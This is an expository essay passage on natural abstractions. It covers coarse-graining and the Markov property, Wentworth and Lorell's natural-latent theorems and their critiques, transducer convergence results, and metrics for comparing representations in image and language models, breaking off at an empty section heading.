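The Markov property does rule out some summaries, and noticing that a summary lacks it can lead an observer to a better one. There are fifteen ways to sort four microstates into groups, and only seven have the property, including the extreme cases of one group and four. One of the eight failures is a lamp that lights only when both bits are 1. When the lamp is off, its chance of lighting at the next step is 0.09 if one of the bits is 1, but 0.01 if neither is. The lamp's history therefore helps predict whether it will light at the next step: the chance is 8.6% if it has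 just gone out and 5.8% if it has been off for a long time. An observer who noticed this would have a reason to look for a hidden variable. The coarsest sorting that has the Markov property and still shows whether the lamp is on is the number of 1s (zero, one or two).

Shalizi and Moore allow a missing variable to be supplied either by building a new instrument or by working it out from past observations. In the lamp example, a counter would show the number of 1s exactly, while the lamp's history gives only the odds. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) makes this difference precise. It calls a variable informationally closed if the best forecast from the variable's own past is as good as the best forecast from the past of the full microstate. The number of 1s and everything in the table are closed, but the lamp isn't. Closed variables can form a branching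 hierarchy, so a system's dynamics need not pick out just one.

Two observers could each meet Shalizi and Moore's standard in full and have no knowledge in common. Suppose one records the first bit and the other records whether the two bits differ. Both variables predict themselves, and neither is a coarser version of the other. At any moment, the first bit's value gives no information about whether the bits differ. If the observers compared their records over time, however, they would find that 90% of the first bit's flips coincide with a change in the other record. From the two records together, they could work out the second bit and everything else about the system.

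### How long the information lasts

The previous sections used the odd-or-even rule as an example of a bad summary of a gas, but whether it is bad depends on the system's dynamics. Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value is 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Each 1 counts towards three cells, and three is odd, so whether the ring's total is odd or even never changes. This makes the odd-or-even rule a useful summary of the ring.

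The same odd-or-even rule is nearly useless in a simple model of a gas, but the Markov property alone doesn't explain why. The Ehrenfest model has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. The number of molecules on the left has the Markov property, because once you know the current number, knowing which molecules they are doesn't improve the forecast. Whether that number is odd or even also has the Markov property, since it changes with probability q wherever the molecules are.

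The difference is how long the information lasts. With 40 molecules and q = 0.1, an average of about 61% of any surplus on one side remains after 100 steps. By then, the odd-or-even variable's correlation with its starting value has fallen to about two ten-billionths.

Shalizi and Moore measure something similar with predictive efficiency, the share of a variable's information that bears on its future. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 bear on the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 0.87. The microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them bear on the microstate a nanosecond later. So energy is the more efficient variable even over an interval a million times longer. In the two-bit system, the efficiency is 0.53 for either bit and 0.32 for whether they differ. This is a reason,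 independent of anyone's taste, to describe the system by its individual bits rather than by whether they differ, although it doesn't favour either bit over the other.

An observer still has to choose how far ahead to predict. Shalizi and Moore point out that if someone checked a litre of gas only once a year, past readings of its pressure and energy would have no predictive value.

### An observer who cares about one molecule

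In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, Soto suggests that pressure would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule. At any pressure, that molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box.

Wentworth replies that pressure, volume and temperature are still the best summary for someone who wants to predict where a single molecule will be much later. The molecules move chaotically, so tiny errors grow very fast, and nobody can forecast that position better than these three variables allow.

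Both claims can be true. After long enough, the best forecast is that the molecule could be anywhere in the box. That forecast depends on the volume but not on the pressure or temperature. So Soto is right that pressure doesn't help, and Wentworth is right that no other summary would do better. By Shalizi and Moore's standard, which removes superfluous distinctions, this observer's macrostate would be the volume alone. Temperature would matter again if the observer also cared about the molecule's speed. In a more extreme case that Wentworth allows for, someone cares only about the tenth binary digit of the position and needs no summary at all.

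Whether errors grow fast enough is an empirical question, and in air they do. Givental (2026) estimates in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics* that a molecule of air collides about five billion times a second, and that each collision multiplies an error in its position by ten or more. An error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which length may have no physical meaning, would grow to the size of a molecule in about 25 collisions, or five nanoseconds. On these figures, making an instrument ten times more precise extends the forecast by one collision, or a fifth of a nanosecond. An observer would need about five billion correct digits to forecast the molecule's path for a full second.

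Wentworth's reply also assumes that the observer's measurements have limited precision. This is true of any observer, however good its instruments, because quantum mechanics limits how exactly a molecule's position and momentum can be known together. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty makes it unclear which object will be hit next. Their estimate is about 25 for bumper cars and 8 for billiard balls, but less than one for the molecules in air or water. *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about thin gases, in which a single collision leaves a molecule's position spread over about thirty times its diameter.

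The limit therefore applies to all observers, but it doesn't make every system unpredictable. Givental notes that in non-chaotic motion, such tiny uncertainties would not become noticeable within the age of the universe. An observer who cared about one planet circling one star could keep predicting its position, and Wentworth's reply would not apply.

The reply has a more serious gap, because someone who loses a molecule's exact path can still know roughly where it is. On Givental's figures, a molecule travels only about 10⁻⁷ metres between collisions. If each collision sends it in a random direction, it ends up about a centimetre away after a second. Someone who could tag a molecule in one corner of a ten-centimetre box of still air could predict which half of the box it would be in several seconds later, but could not do so from pressure, volume and temperature alone.

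The Ehrenfest model gives the same result exactly. The chamber a particular molecule is in now helps predict which chamber it will be in later, and this predictive value fades at the same rate as that of a surplus in the total count. So the dynamics do allow a macrostate about one molecule, for an observer who can identify it by a tag and doesn't look too far ahead. Wentworth did specify that the two times should not be too close together, but for a box of air this has to mean minutes, not the few nanoseconds in which the exact path is lost.

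### What survives chaos

Wentworth's argument is strongest for conserved quantities, such as the total energy of an isolated gas. In *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth argues that even a superintelligence would end up tracking the gas's energy, because its forecasts of everything else would become no better than chance. An earlier essay, *The Telephone Theorem*, applies the idea to any long chain of influences, where information is eventually lost unless every link preserves it perfectly.

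A good long-range summary has to be insensitive to small errors as well as conserved. In a gas that followed classical laws exactly, "the half of the box that this molecule was in at noon" would be conserved, since someone could in principle calculate it from the later microstate. But the slightest error in the positions would ruin the calculation. Wentworth suggests that quantities with both properties are rare. For example, suppose a randomly chosen rule turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the inputs typically has less than a thousand-trillionth of a bit of information about the output.

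In *Quasiclassical Coarse Graining and Thermodynamic Entropy*, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle also start from conservation. They divide space into small volumes and average the energy, momentum and number of particles in each. These averages change slowly, because energy, momentum and particles can leave a volume only by moving into a neighbouring one. The averages therefore obey their own equations, such as those of fluid flow. Gell-Mann and Hartle say that the "maximal" descriptions of this kind, meaning the most detailed ones that still follow approximately classical laws, are a feature of the universe and not a matter of choice. Shalizi and Moore's partition, by contrast, is as coarse as possible without losing predictions.

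In a footnote, Gell-Mann and Hartle leave open whether other descriptions, incompatible with these, might be just as predictable and useful. Observers who used incompatible descriptions would be unable to reconcile them the way observers of the two-bit system always can, by tracking both bits. No more detailed quantum description with consistent probabilities includes two incompatible ones.

### Sensors and instruments

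Wentworth defended pressure by saying that observers don't get to pick their macrostates, because their observations determine what they can distinguish. Soto accepts this but draws a different conclusion. If S is the set of coarse-grainings that an observer can track, then pressure, volume and temperature are natural because they summarize nearly everything in S. Wentworth agrees with Soto that an observer with different sensors would have a different S, and perhaps a different natural summary.

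As with entropy, this dependence on the observer is a physical fact, not a matter of opinion. Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó warn in *On the emergence of macrostates* that two observers' readings may match perfectly even when the observers share no macrostate.

Soto and Wentworth then consider whether instruments would gradually remove such differences. Someone with a thermal camera can use infrared almost as if it were visible. Access to more variables is often useful, so capable observers will keep finding ways to gain it. Both find it plausible that these observers would end up tracking much the same variables, although Soto would like to see quantitative arguments for this.

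This step extends a claim about gases to learners in general, and it depends on two empirical premises. One is that the variables an observer can sense are physically connected to those it can't. In the two-bit system they are not, so someone who saw only the first bit could never detect the second. Our universe seems much better connected. People have detected radio waves, isotopes and neutrinos through their effects on things they can see. That is good evidence for the premise, but it can't rule out variables that have never affected anything we can observe.

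Observers must also have a reason to look for abstractions. Wentworth argues that many goals give them one, and uses the example of a game whose players learn the winning conditions only late on. Until then, it helps them to gather resources and information that will be useful whatever the conditions turn out to be, which means keeping track of many abstractions. One commenter objected that any real agent can keep track of only a tiny fraction of the available abstractions, and may need to master many other concepts, each building on the last, before it can understand a new one. This seems right. Wentworth's argument implies that capable observers can learn one another's concepts, but they may not have done so at any given time. Whether Soto's worry about an AI with alien goals is justified depends on how much observers' concepts still differ, which has to be measured in actual learners.

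### Is "useful for many purposes" circular?

Soto's most general objection applies to any attempt to call an abstraction natural because it is useful. Pressure helps us predict the temperature of a room or whether a person could survive in it, but this makes pressure important only if we already care about temperature or survival. Soto argues in *Why does generalization work* that nobody can show that pressure matters from the microstates alone.

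Soto disagrees with the natural reply that pressure is useful for predicting many things, whatever one cares about. Soto argues from combinatorics that for any coarse-graining, however odd, one can construct just as many others that it helps to predict.

The objection's combinatorics are correct, but they leave out the dynamics. In the two-bit system, exchanging the labels of the microstates 10 and 11 turns "the second bit is 1" into "the bits differ". Each variable that one helps to identify therefore has a counterpart for the other, so the two are equally useful by a simple count. But the second bit carries 0.53 bits of information about its own next value, compared with 0.32 for whether the bits differ. These figures depend on how often the bits flip, which the observer doesn't choose. The objection therefore shows that we can't find natural abstractions by counting what they predict,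 but it doesn't rule out judging them by how well and how long they predict themselves. That standard still leaves some ties. Exchanging the two bits doesn't change the dynamics, so only an observer's interests could favour one over the other.

Ease of measurement also favours some coarse-grainings. A commenter on *Why does generalization work* imagines someone who defines "red" as a scattered list of wavelengths, such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres, instead of a continuous range. A rough average would no longer identify the colour, so this person would need a more precise instrument, and precision takes physical resources. Soto holds that an observer made of very different patterns might find different things easy to measure. This is conceivable, but relabelling the wavelengths would not be enough. The observer's sensors would have to be made of something that responds alike to 402 and 780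 nanometres and differently to most wavelengths in between.

Soto goes further and asks whether a universe that looks random to us might be full of patterns, and even observers, that we can't recognize. Another commenter offered homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it is still encrypted, as a small-scale example. The computer follows a definite program, but its data look like noise to anyone without the key. So a pattern can be perfectly regular and still be invisible to most observers. The example is special, though, because people designed the encryption to hide the pattern, and it runs on computers whose voltages and temperatures any engineer can measure. Whether nature contains hidden patterns of this kind is an empirical question that the combinatorial argument can't settle.

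We still need to explain why some variables are useful across many systems. Shalizi and Moore admit they can't explain why temperature is a good macrovariable for almost everything, including materials whose microscopic physics has little in common. Their theory starts from one observer's record of one system. To explain why observers with separate records should arrive at the same variable, we need to know when one observer's variables determine another's.

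## Theorems on when two learners' concepts translate into each other

Two learners can make exactly the same predictions and still explain what they see in different terms. No observation can then decide between their models, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts can still be translated. If one learner's concept meets two conditions, any other learner who makes the same predictions, and fully explains them, can calculate that concept from its own.

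### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations, as a doctor might use an infection to explain a fever and a rash. Suppose two learners, Ann and Ben, both observe X₁ and X₂, which could be the contents of two distant regions of space, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Ann explains the observations with a latent Λ, and Ben uses his own latent, which may look nothing like hers.

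Ann's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value, as the readings of the two faulty thermometers were given the true temperature. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Ann's and Ben's latents are both mediators, since a full explanation should account for all the correlation between the observations.

A latent is redundant if either observation is enough to work it out without the other. That means there are two functions for which

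Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, if several small patches of a photograph each show part of a red bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because any one patch reveals it. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant latent. A redundant latent R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given the value of Ben's mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself given that value, which is possible only if it is constant. Ben can therefore calculate R from the value of his mediator.

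If Ann's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Ben can calculate it from any mediator he uses. If Ben's latent is also natural, Ann can calculate his from hers. The two latents then differ only in their labels, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do.

Ann can be sure that Ben can calculate her latent from his only if hers is redundant. Ben could use X₁ itself as his latent, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. He could then calculate Ann's latent only if it is a function of X₁. He could equally well have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too.

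A natural latent is therefore both the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this gives learners a reason to converge. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any one of its inputs will tend to keep whatever is redundant. The case for convergence depends heavily on this informal argument, because the theorem sets no limit on how hard the translation is to compute. If Ben stored an encrypted copy of Ann's latent, his version would determine hers exactly, but nobody without the key could read it.

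### A coin and a gas

Real latents rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fall short, in bits. The mediation error, ε_med, is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know the mediator. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one of the observations. The theorem then becomes

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

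In their example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, this bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

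This translation goes in only one direction, because the median doesn't determine the bias. The median also isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. If heads were the majority in both, the first batch might have had 510 heads or 990, and knowing which would help to predict the second.

The bias is a better candidate, but a single batch can't determine it exactly, so Carol would have to round it. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. If she rounds the bias down to a multiple of 0.1, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, but the rounded value fails to explain about one of the 3.9 shared bits. If she rounds to a multiple of 0.01, the rounded value explains nearly all the shared information, but one batch leaves more than two bits of uncertainty about it. More flips would not remove this trade-off, although the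 errors would become a smaller share of the total.

Temperature qualifies for similar reasons. When air is at equilibrium in a fixed container, the speeds of the roughly 25 million molecules in one cubic micrometre are enough to estimate the temperature to about a twentieth of a degree. Every other cube of that size gives almost the same estimate, so temperature is nearly redundant. Collisions scramble the remaining details, so two cubes that aren't too close together are nearly independent given the temperature. People who sample different corners of the gas can therefore each work out its temperature, which helps to explain why observers with separate records arrive at the same variable. Shalizi and Moore's account left that question open.

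The two observations can also be separated in time rather than space. If a system runs for long enough that only some conserved quantity survives, that quantity is approximately a natural latent between the system's initial and final states. This generalizes Wentworth's earlier argument about the energy of a gas.

### What the learners must already share

The theorem doesn't mention Ann's or Ben's goals, but it still depends on the observers because it assumes that they have some observations in common. They can disagree about other things they observe, but the theorem doesn't apply to those. In the system of two randomly flipping bits, an observer who records only the first bit and one who records only whether the bits differ don't share the X₁ and X₂ that the theorem requires.

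They must also divide what they observe in the same way. Suppose two rooms have the same temperature and air pressure, which vary independently, and each room has a thermometer and a barometer. If Ann groups the readings by room, each group reveals both quantities, so temperature and pressure together form a natural latent. If Ben puts both thermometers in one group and both barometers in the other, the groups share no information, and his natural latent is empty. The size of the groups matters too. One roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but 500 rolls reveal a good deal, so the bias is close to a natural latent only if each group contains many rolls.

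Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this. Such a separation seems a reasonable default for learners whose sensors each sit in one place, but it is less obvious how to divide a language or an economy into parts.

Even when learners agree on all of this, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. The two-bit system doesn't meet this condition when X₁ is the first bit now and X₂ is the same bit one step later, after a 10% chance of flipping. All four combinations of values are possible, so the two functions can always be equal only if both are constant, and a constant explains none of the 0.53 bits of information that X₁ and X₂ share. The lowest total error for any function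 of the two values is 0.47 bits, which we get by using the present bit as the latent. So a variable can pass Shalizi and Moore's test, by predicting its own future as well as its whole history does, without being a natural latent between its present and future.

### Almost the same predictions

Ann and Ben also had to make identical predictions, which no two real learners do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows by counterexample that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee nearly identical natural latents.

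Suppose Ann and Ben are watching a channel that carries a million random bits. Ann is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Ben is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Ann's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Ben's is empty because he expects almost no correlation between input and output. Under its owner's predictions, each latent meets the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit, yet the two differ by a million bits.

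The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. It is the average evidence, in bits, that someone would gain for the true set over the other. For Ann and Ben it is about 50 bits in either direction. That is tiny compared with a million, but it would be odd to call their predictions close, since they would bet against each other at odds of a quadrillion to one. Wentworth suggests that the measure may be partly at fault. Some commenters doubted that there was a fault, because a scientist can rightly reorganise their concepts after a single decisive experiment.

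This reply works for learners who have watched the channel, since comparing the first hundred or so of the million bits would settle their disagreement. It is weaker for situations neither learner has encountered, because no observations have brought their tiny probabilities into agreement.

Wentworth also found a partial remedy. Redrawing parts of the data at random gives other natural latents for the same two sets of predictions. These latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the message, but Ann and Ben agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies. A later addition to the essay proves a general bound of this kind, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

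Another approach is to require a latent to stay natural when the mixture changes. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a firm that predicts share prices by averaging several models. If "market conditions" remains a natural latent however the firm weights the models, it is natural in every one of them. It would fail this test if one of the models just produced random numbers. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* still describes tiny mixtures as the main loophole in the case for translation, which experiments could resolve.

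### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

Many useful latents can't be determined exactly from what we observe. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of a cold bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If you can see the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is. This makes the temperature a stochastic natural latent, meaning that either observation alone gives nearly all the information about it that both would give together, without determining its value. A deterministic natural latent, the kind defined above, would be something like "cold enough to fog the mirror".

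The translation theorem is much cleaner for deterministic latents. With stochastic ones, Ben may only be able to reproduce Ann's latent with random noise added. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too. This is easy to show when the stochastic latent is exact, because we can strip out the noise.

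*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) announced a proof of the approximate case after four months of work. The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that a latent remains nearly redundant when replaced with a random draw based on only one of the observations. About two months later, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a counterexample.

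The lemma's proof shrank all the errors towards zero, then used an approximation that holds only when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to one. Shrinking the errors doesn't ensure that the ratio is close to one. Probabilities of one in a trillion and two in a trillion are extremely close, but one is double the other. Harwood and Gillen later found cases in which the error after resampling is larger than the original error by an arbitrarily large factor. For a while, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was an over 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

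The conjecture turned out to be true. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) first repaired the lemma by measuring errors differently. Lorell then worked with language models for about a month and proved the original conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (*Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, 2026). The proof shows that for any stochastic natural latent, there is a deterministic one whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. Other contributors soon reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it can't be less than 1.948. Another proof covers any number of observations.

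A factor of 96 gives a useful guarantee only when the original error is very small. A total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. If the true factor is about 2, as numerical tests suggest, that bound would be about 0.02 bits. For Carol's coin, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, because each batch adds about half a bit to what the other reveals about the bias. Rounding the bias down to a multiple of 0.1 raises the total error to only about 1.6 bits and makes the latent deterministic.

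### Two critiques of Wentworth's mathematics

Some of the strongest criticism of this research predates the current theorems. Nate Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, shares Wentworth's hope that any sufficiently capable mind might need concepts such as "window", just as it would need the concept of energy. But Soares found the mathematics much weaker than the claims Wentworth based on it.

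Soares objected to a theorem about infinitely many variables. Suppose we repeatedly choose one variable and redraw it given all the others. Wentworth claimed that whatever this process conserves accounts for all the information that variables share with others far enough away. Soares could not find a useful version for finitely many variables, and the world contains only finitely many windows. Soares also worried that defining a window by the properties we could infer from other windows is circular, since we would first need to know which objects are windows.

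Another objection concerns the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. For some kinds of data, a short summary captures everything relevant to an unknown quantity, however much data we collect. With coin flips, the number of heads and the number of flips are all we need to estimate the bias. The theorem describes the mathematical form that such data must have. Wentworth hoped to use it to explain why the world has short summaries, but Soares pointed out that it assumes a short summary exists. That leaves open why there are so many such summaries and how to find them.

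Wentworth called this second problem a great big gap in the theorems and, in reply to the review, admitted underestimating how hard the finite case would be. *Natural Latents* largely fixes the finite case, since its main theorem needs only two observations and gives its errors in bits. It doesn't close the other gap, because the redundancy condition requires that a suitable summary of each observation exists. Soares's complaint now applies to that condition, which is one of the theorem's stated assumptions.

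Soares recommends a more thorough critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They also object to the reliance on infinite limits. They point out that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables, and that no theorem shows that real learners will use the abstractions it identifies. The last two objections still stand, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that learners agree on this division, and their argument that learners with limited bandwidth will converge on natural latents is not a proof.

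Soares expects that loosening the definition enough to include windows would let in a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind uses will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. The theorems are compatible with this, since Ben may never have a reason to calculate Ann's concept even though they show that he could.

### Learners that predict what occurs together

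Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about how the learners learn. In their model, the world is a series of discrete events, which a learner sees only through observations such as photographs or sentences. The learner is contrastive, meaning it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random.

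The learner represents each observation x as a vector f(x) and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors, which is large when they are long and point the same way. For an ideal learner, the best score depends only on how much more often the two observations occur together than they would by chance:

f(x₁) · f(x₂) = log [P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁) P(x₂))] + constant

For example, if two observations each make up 1% of the data, they would appear together in 0.01% of pairs by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.05% of pairs, the ratio is five, and its logarithm is about 2.3 bits.

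The table of these scores is the learner's kernel, and it records which things the learner treats as similar. If events and observations correspond one-to-one, the observations occur together exactly as often as the events do. A learner trained on photographs and one trained on sentences would then have the same kernel, because both kernels would depend only on the events.

The derivation therefore needs a one-to-one match between observations and events, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only in that case. Suppose red apples appear with some object five times as often as chance would predict, while green apples appear with it exactly as often as chance would predict. A learner with a colour camera gets logarithms of about 2.3 and 0 bits for these two ratios. If the two kinds of apple are equally common and look identical in black and white, a learner with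 a black-and-white camera gets a single ratio of three, or about 1.6 bits. The second learner has made no mistake, but its kernel differs from the first's, and no amount of training on the same black-and-white pictures would remove the difference.

Real observations are almost never one-to-one. A sentence about a dog leaves out most of what a photograph would show, and many photographs would fit the same sentence. The derivation also assumes that both learners meet the same events with the same frequencies, have vectors with enough dimensions, and reach the best possible solution. It explains well why convergence might happen under favourable conditions, but it doesn't estimate how much convergence to expect when these conditions hold only roughly.

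Like Wentworth and Lorell, Huh and colleagues assume that the learners agree about the probabilities of what they observe. They also assume a particular way of learning, which lets them derive a geometry of similarities instead of a single shared variable. But this geometry doesn't determine the individual numbers in the vectors. Rotating all of a learner's vectors together leaves every inner product the same, so two learners could have identical kernels and still represent "apple" along different axes.

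### Machines with hidden states

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a learner that acts on the world and keeps track of how the world responds, a case that none of the results above covers. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. It takes an action as input, then produces an output and moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities. Its interface lists the probability of every output sequence for every action sequence. An outsider can test this interface, which the machine produces through its hidden states.

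One small transducer outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the action is "continue", and pauses when it is "stay". It needs only two states, but a machine with four states in a ring can do the same job. Merging opposite states turns the larger machine into the smaller one without changing any outputs. If every machine with a given interface could be simplified to the same small machine in this way, all of them would share some structure. Cifuentes asks whether this happens, and whether it still happens when the interfaces are only approximately the same.

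Whether two learners' concepts translate into each other depends on the kind of transducer. Cifuentes gives a simple interface whose machines have no common simplification when their hidden states are unrestricted. This remains true even if we allow the probabilities at each step to be wrong by any amount less than one half. So two learners that behave identically can have internal structures that don't reduce to any shared one.

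The result is better for linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose transitions are linear maps. Their intermediate numbers, unlike probabilities, can be negative. If an interface needs only a finite number of dimensions, the smallest linear machines for all sufficiently similar interfaces translate approximately into the smallest machine for the original interface. The error is at most proportional to the difference between the interfaces. Larger machines also translate, but Cifuentes has no uniform limit on their error.

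Cifuentes also considers predictive transducers, whose hidden states contain no information about the future beyond what is in the past record. For any interface, the states of the smallest such machine correspond to Shalizi and Moore's causal states, extended to include actions. Every exact predictive machine simplifies to this smallest one, but the result can fail when the interfaces differ even slightly. Cifuentes constructs interfaces arbitrarily close to a given one for which any translation between their smallest predictive machines has an error of at least one half.

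The cause is similar to that in the tiny-mixtures example. Two machines may behave almost identically overall but completely differently after some very rare history. The rare history hardly affects the distance between the interfaces, yet each machine needs a state for it, and those states don't match. Cifuentes restores the result with a stricter measure of distance, which compares the machines' predictions after every possible history, however unlikely. If the predictions are close enough by this measure, the smallest machines match to within the same error.

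In one three-state example, "close enough" means that the two learners' predictions differ by less than one twelfth after every history. This is easy to meet when every history is common. It is much harder to meet, or even to check, in a complicated world, where most possible histories never occur in anyone's data.

Whether these results apply to neural networks depends on what the networks contain. Earlier experiments have found some evidence of predictive states inside them, but Cifuentes knows of none that has found linear transducers. Cifuentes suspects that networks favour linear transducers, because they already store their representations as vectors. If so, a linear map should translate between the representations of networks trained on similar data, and researchers can measure whether it does.

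## Whether trained models agree more than chance would produce

If two networks have similar concepts, a linear map may be able to translate one network's representations into the other's. Huh and colleagues list several experiments in which this worked. In one, a single linear map from an image network into a language model was enough for the pair to caption pictures and answer questions about them. But a good fit alone can be very weak evidence of similar concepts, because the map has so many adjustable numbers. With 1,000 inputs and vectors of 4,096 numbers, some linear map will match almost any set of representations to any other.

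Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the networks without any fitting. They give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs end up close together in each network's representations.

### Three ways to score agreement

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. If A(i) is the set of input i's nearest neighbours in the first model and B(i) is the set in the second, then for n inputs

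overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

This score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, what order they come in, or where the other inputs lie.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each model, we subtract the average vector and make a table of the inner products between all the inputs. If the two tables are K and L, the linear version of CKA is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

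The score is between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if we rotate or enlarge all of one model's vectors together. Large entries count most, so a few inputs far from the average can dominate the score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model, ranks them, and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = corr(ranked distances in A, ranked distances in B)

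RSA uses only the order of the distances and counts every pair equally. A set of 1,024 inputs has 523,776 pairs, and at most 2% of them join an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. RSA therefore mostly reflects how the models rank pairs of largely unrelated inputs.

The three scores can differ even in a small example. Suppose one model places five items on a line at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and another places them at the squares of these numbers (0, 1, 9, 36 and 100). Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. Linear CKA is about 0.93, because for points on a line it equals the square of the ordinary correlation. RSA is about 0.96. It falls short of 1 because 6 is closer to 10 than to 0, but 36 is closer to 0 than to 100.

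CKA can also give the higher score. If the inputs form two tight clumps that are far apart, two models that agree on the clumps will have a CKA close to 1, even if they arrange the inputs inside each clump quite differently.

To interpret these numbers, we need to know what unrelated models would score. There are 120 ways to pair the first model's five items with the second's, and only the correct pairing gives an overlap of 1. Across all 120, overlap and CKA both average 0.25, and RSA averages zero.

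### Comparing pictures with captions

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Some of the image networks had learned to classify pictures, others had learned from unlabeled pictures, and the CLIP networks had learned to match pictures with captions.

For each picture and its caption, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many matched. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers will agree best.

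Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image networks, and more capable image networks agreed more with the language models. CLIP had the highest agreement, as we might expect since it learned from captions, and its agreement fell after further training to classify images. In a separate comparison of 78 image networks, those that could solve more of 19 test tasks had representations that were more alike.

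The highest overlap between a language model and an image network was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. This is still far above chance, since unrelated models would be expected to share about 1% of their neighbours (10/1,023), or 0.1 out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

But two models can score 0.16 without sharing much detail. Suppose they agree only on how to sort the pictures into sixteen groups of 64, and each picks ten neighbours for a picture at random from its group. Their expected overlap is 10/63, or about 0.16.

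The scores may be low partly because the captions are short. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model summarise detailed descriptions of pictures at several lengths. Agreement rose as the captions got longer.

The choice of score also matters. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They preferred nearest neighbours because the exact similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That reason is sensible, but scores that behave so differently should be compared on a common standard, such as how far each is above its own chance level.

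### Why larger networks can score higher by chance

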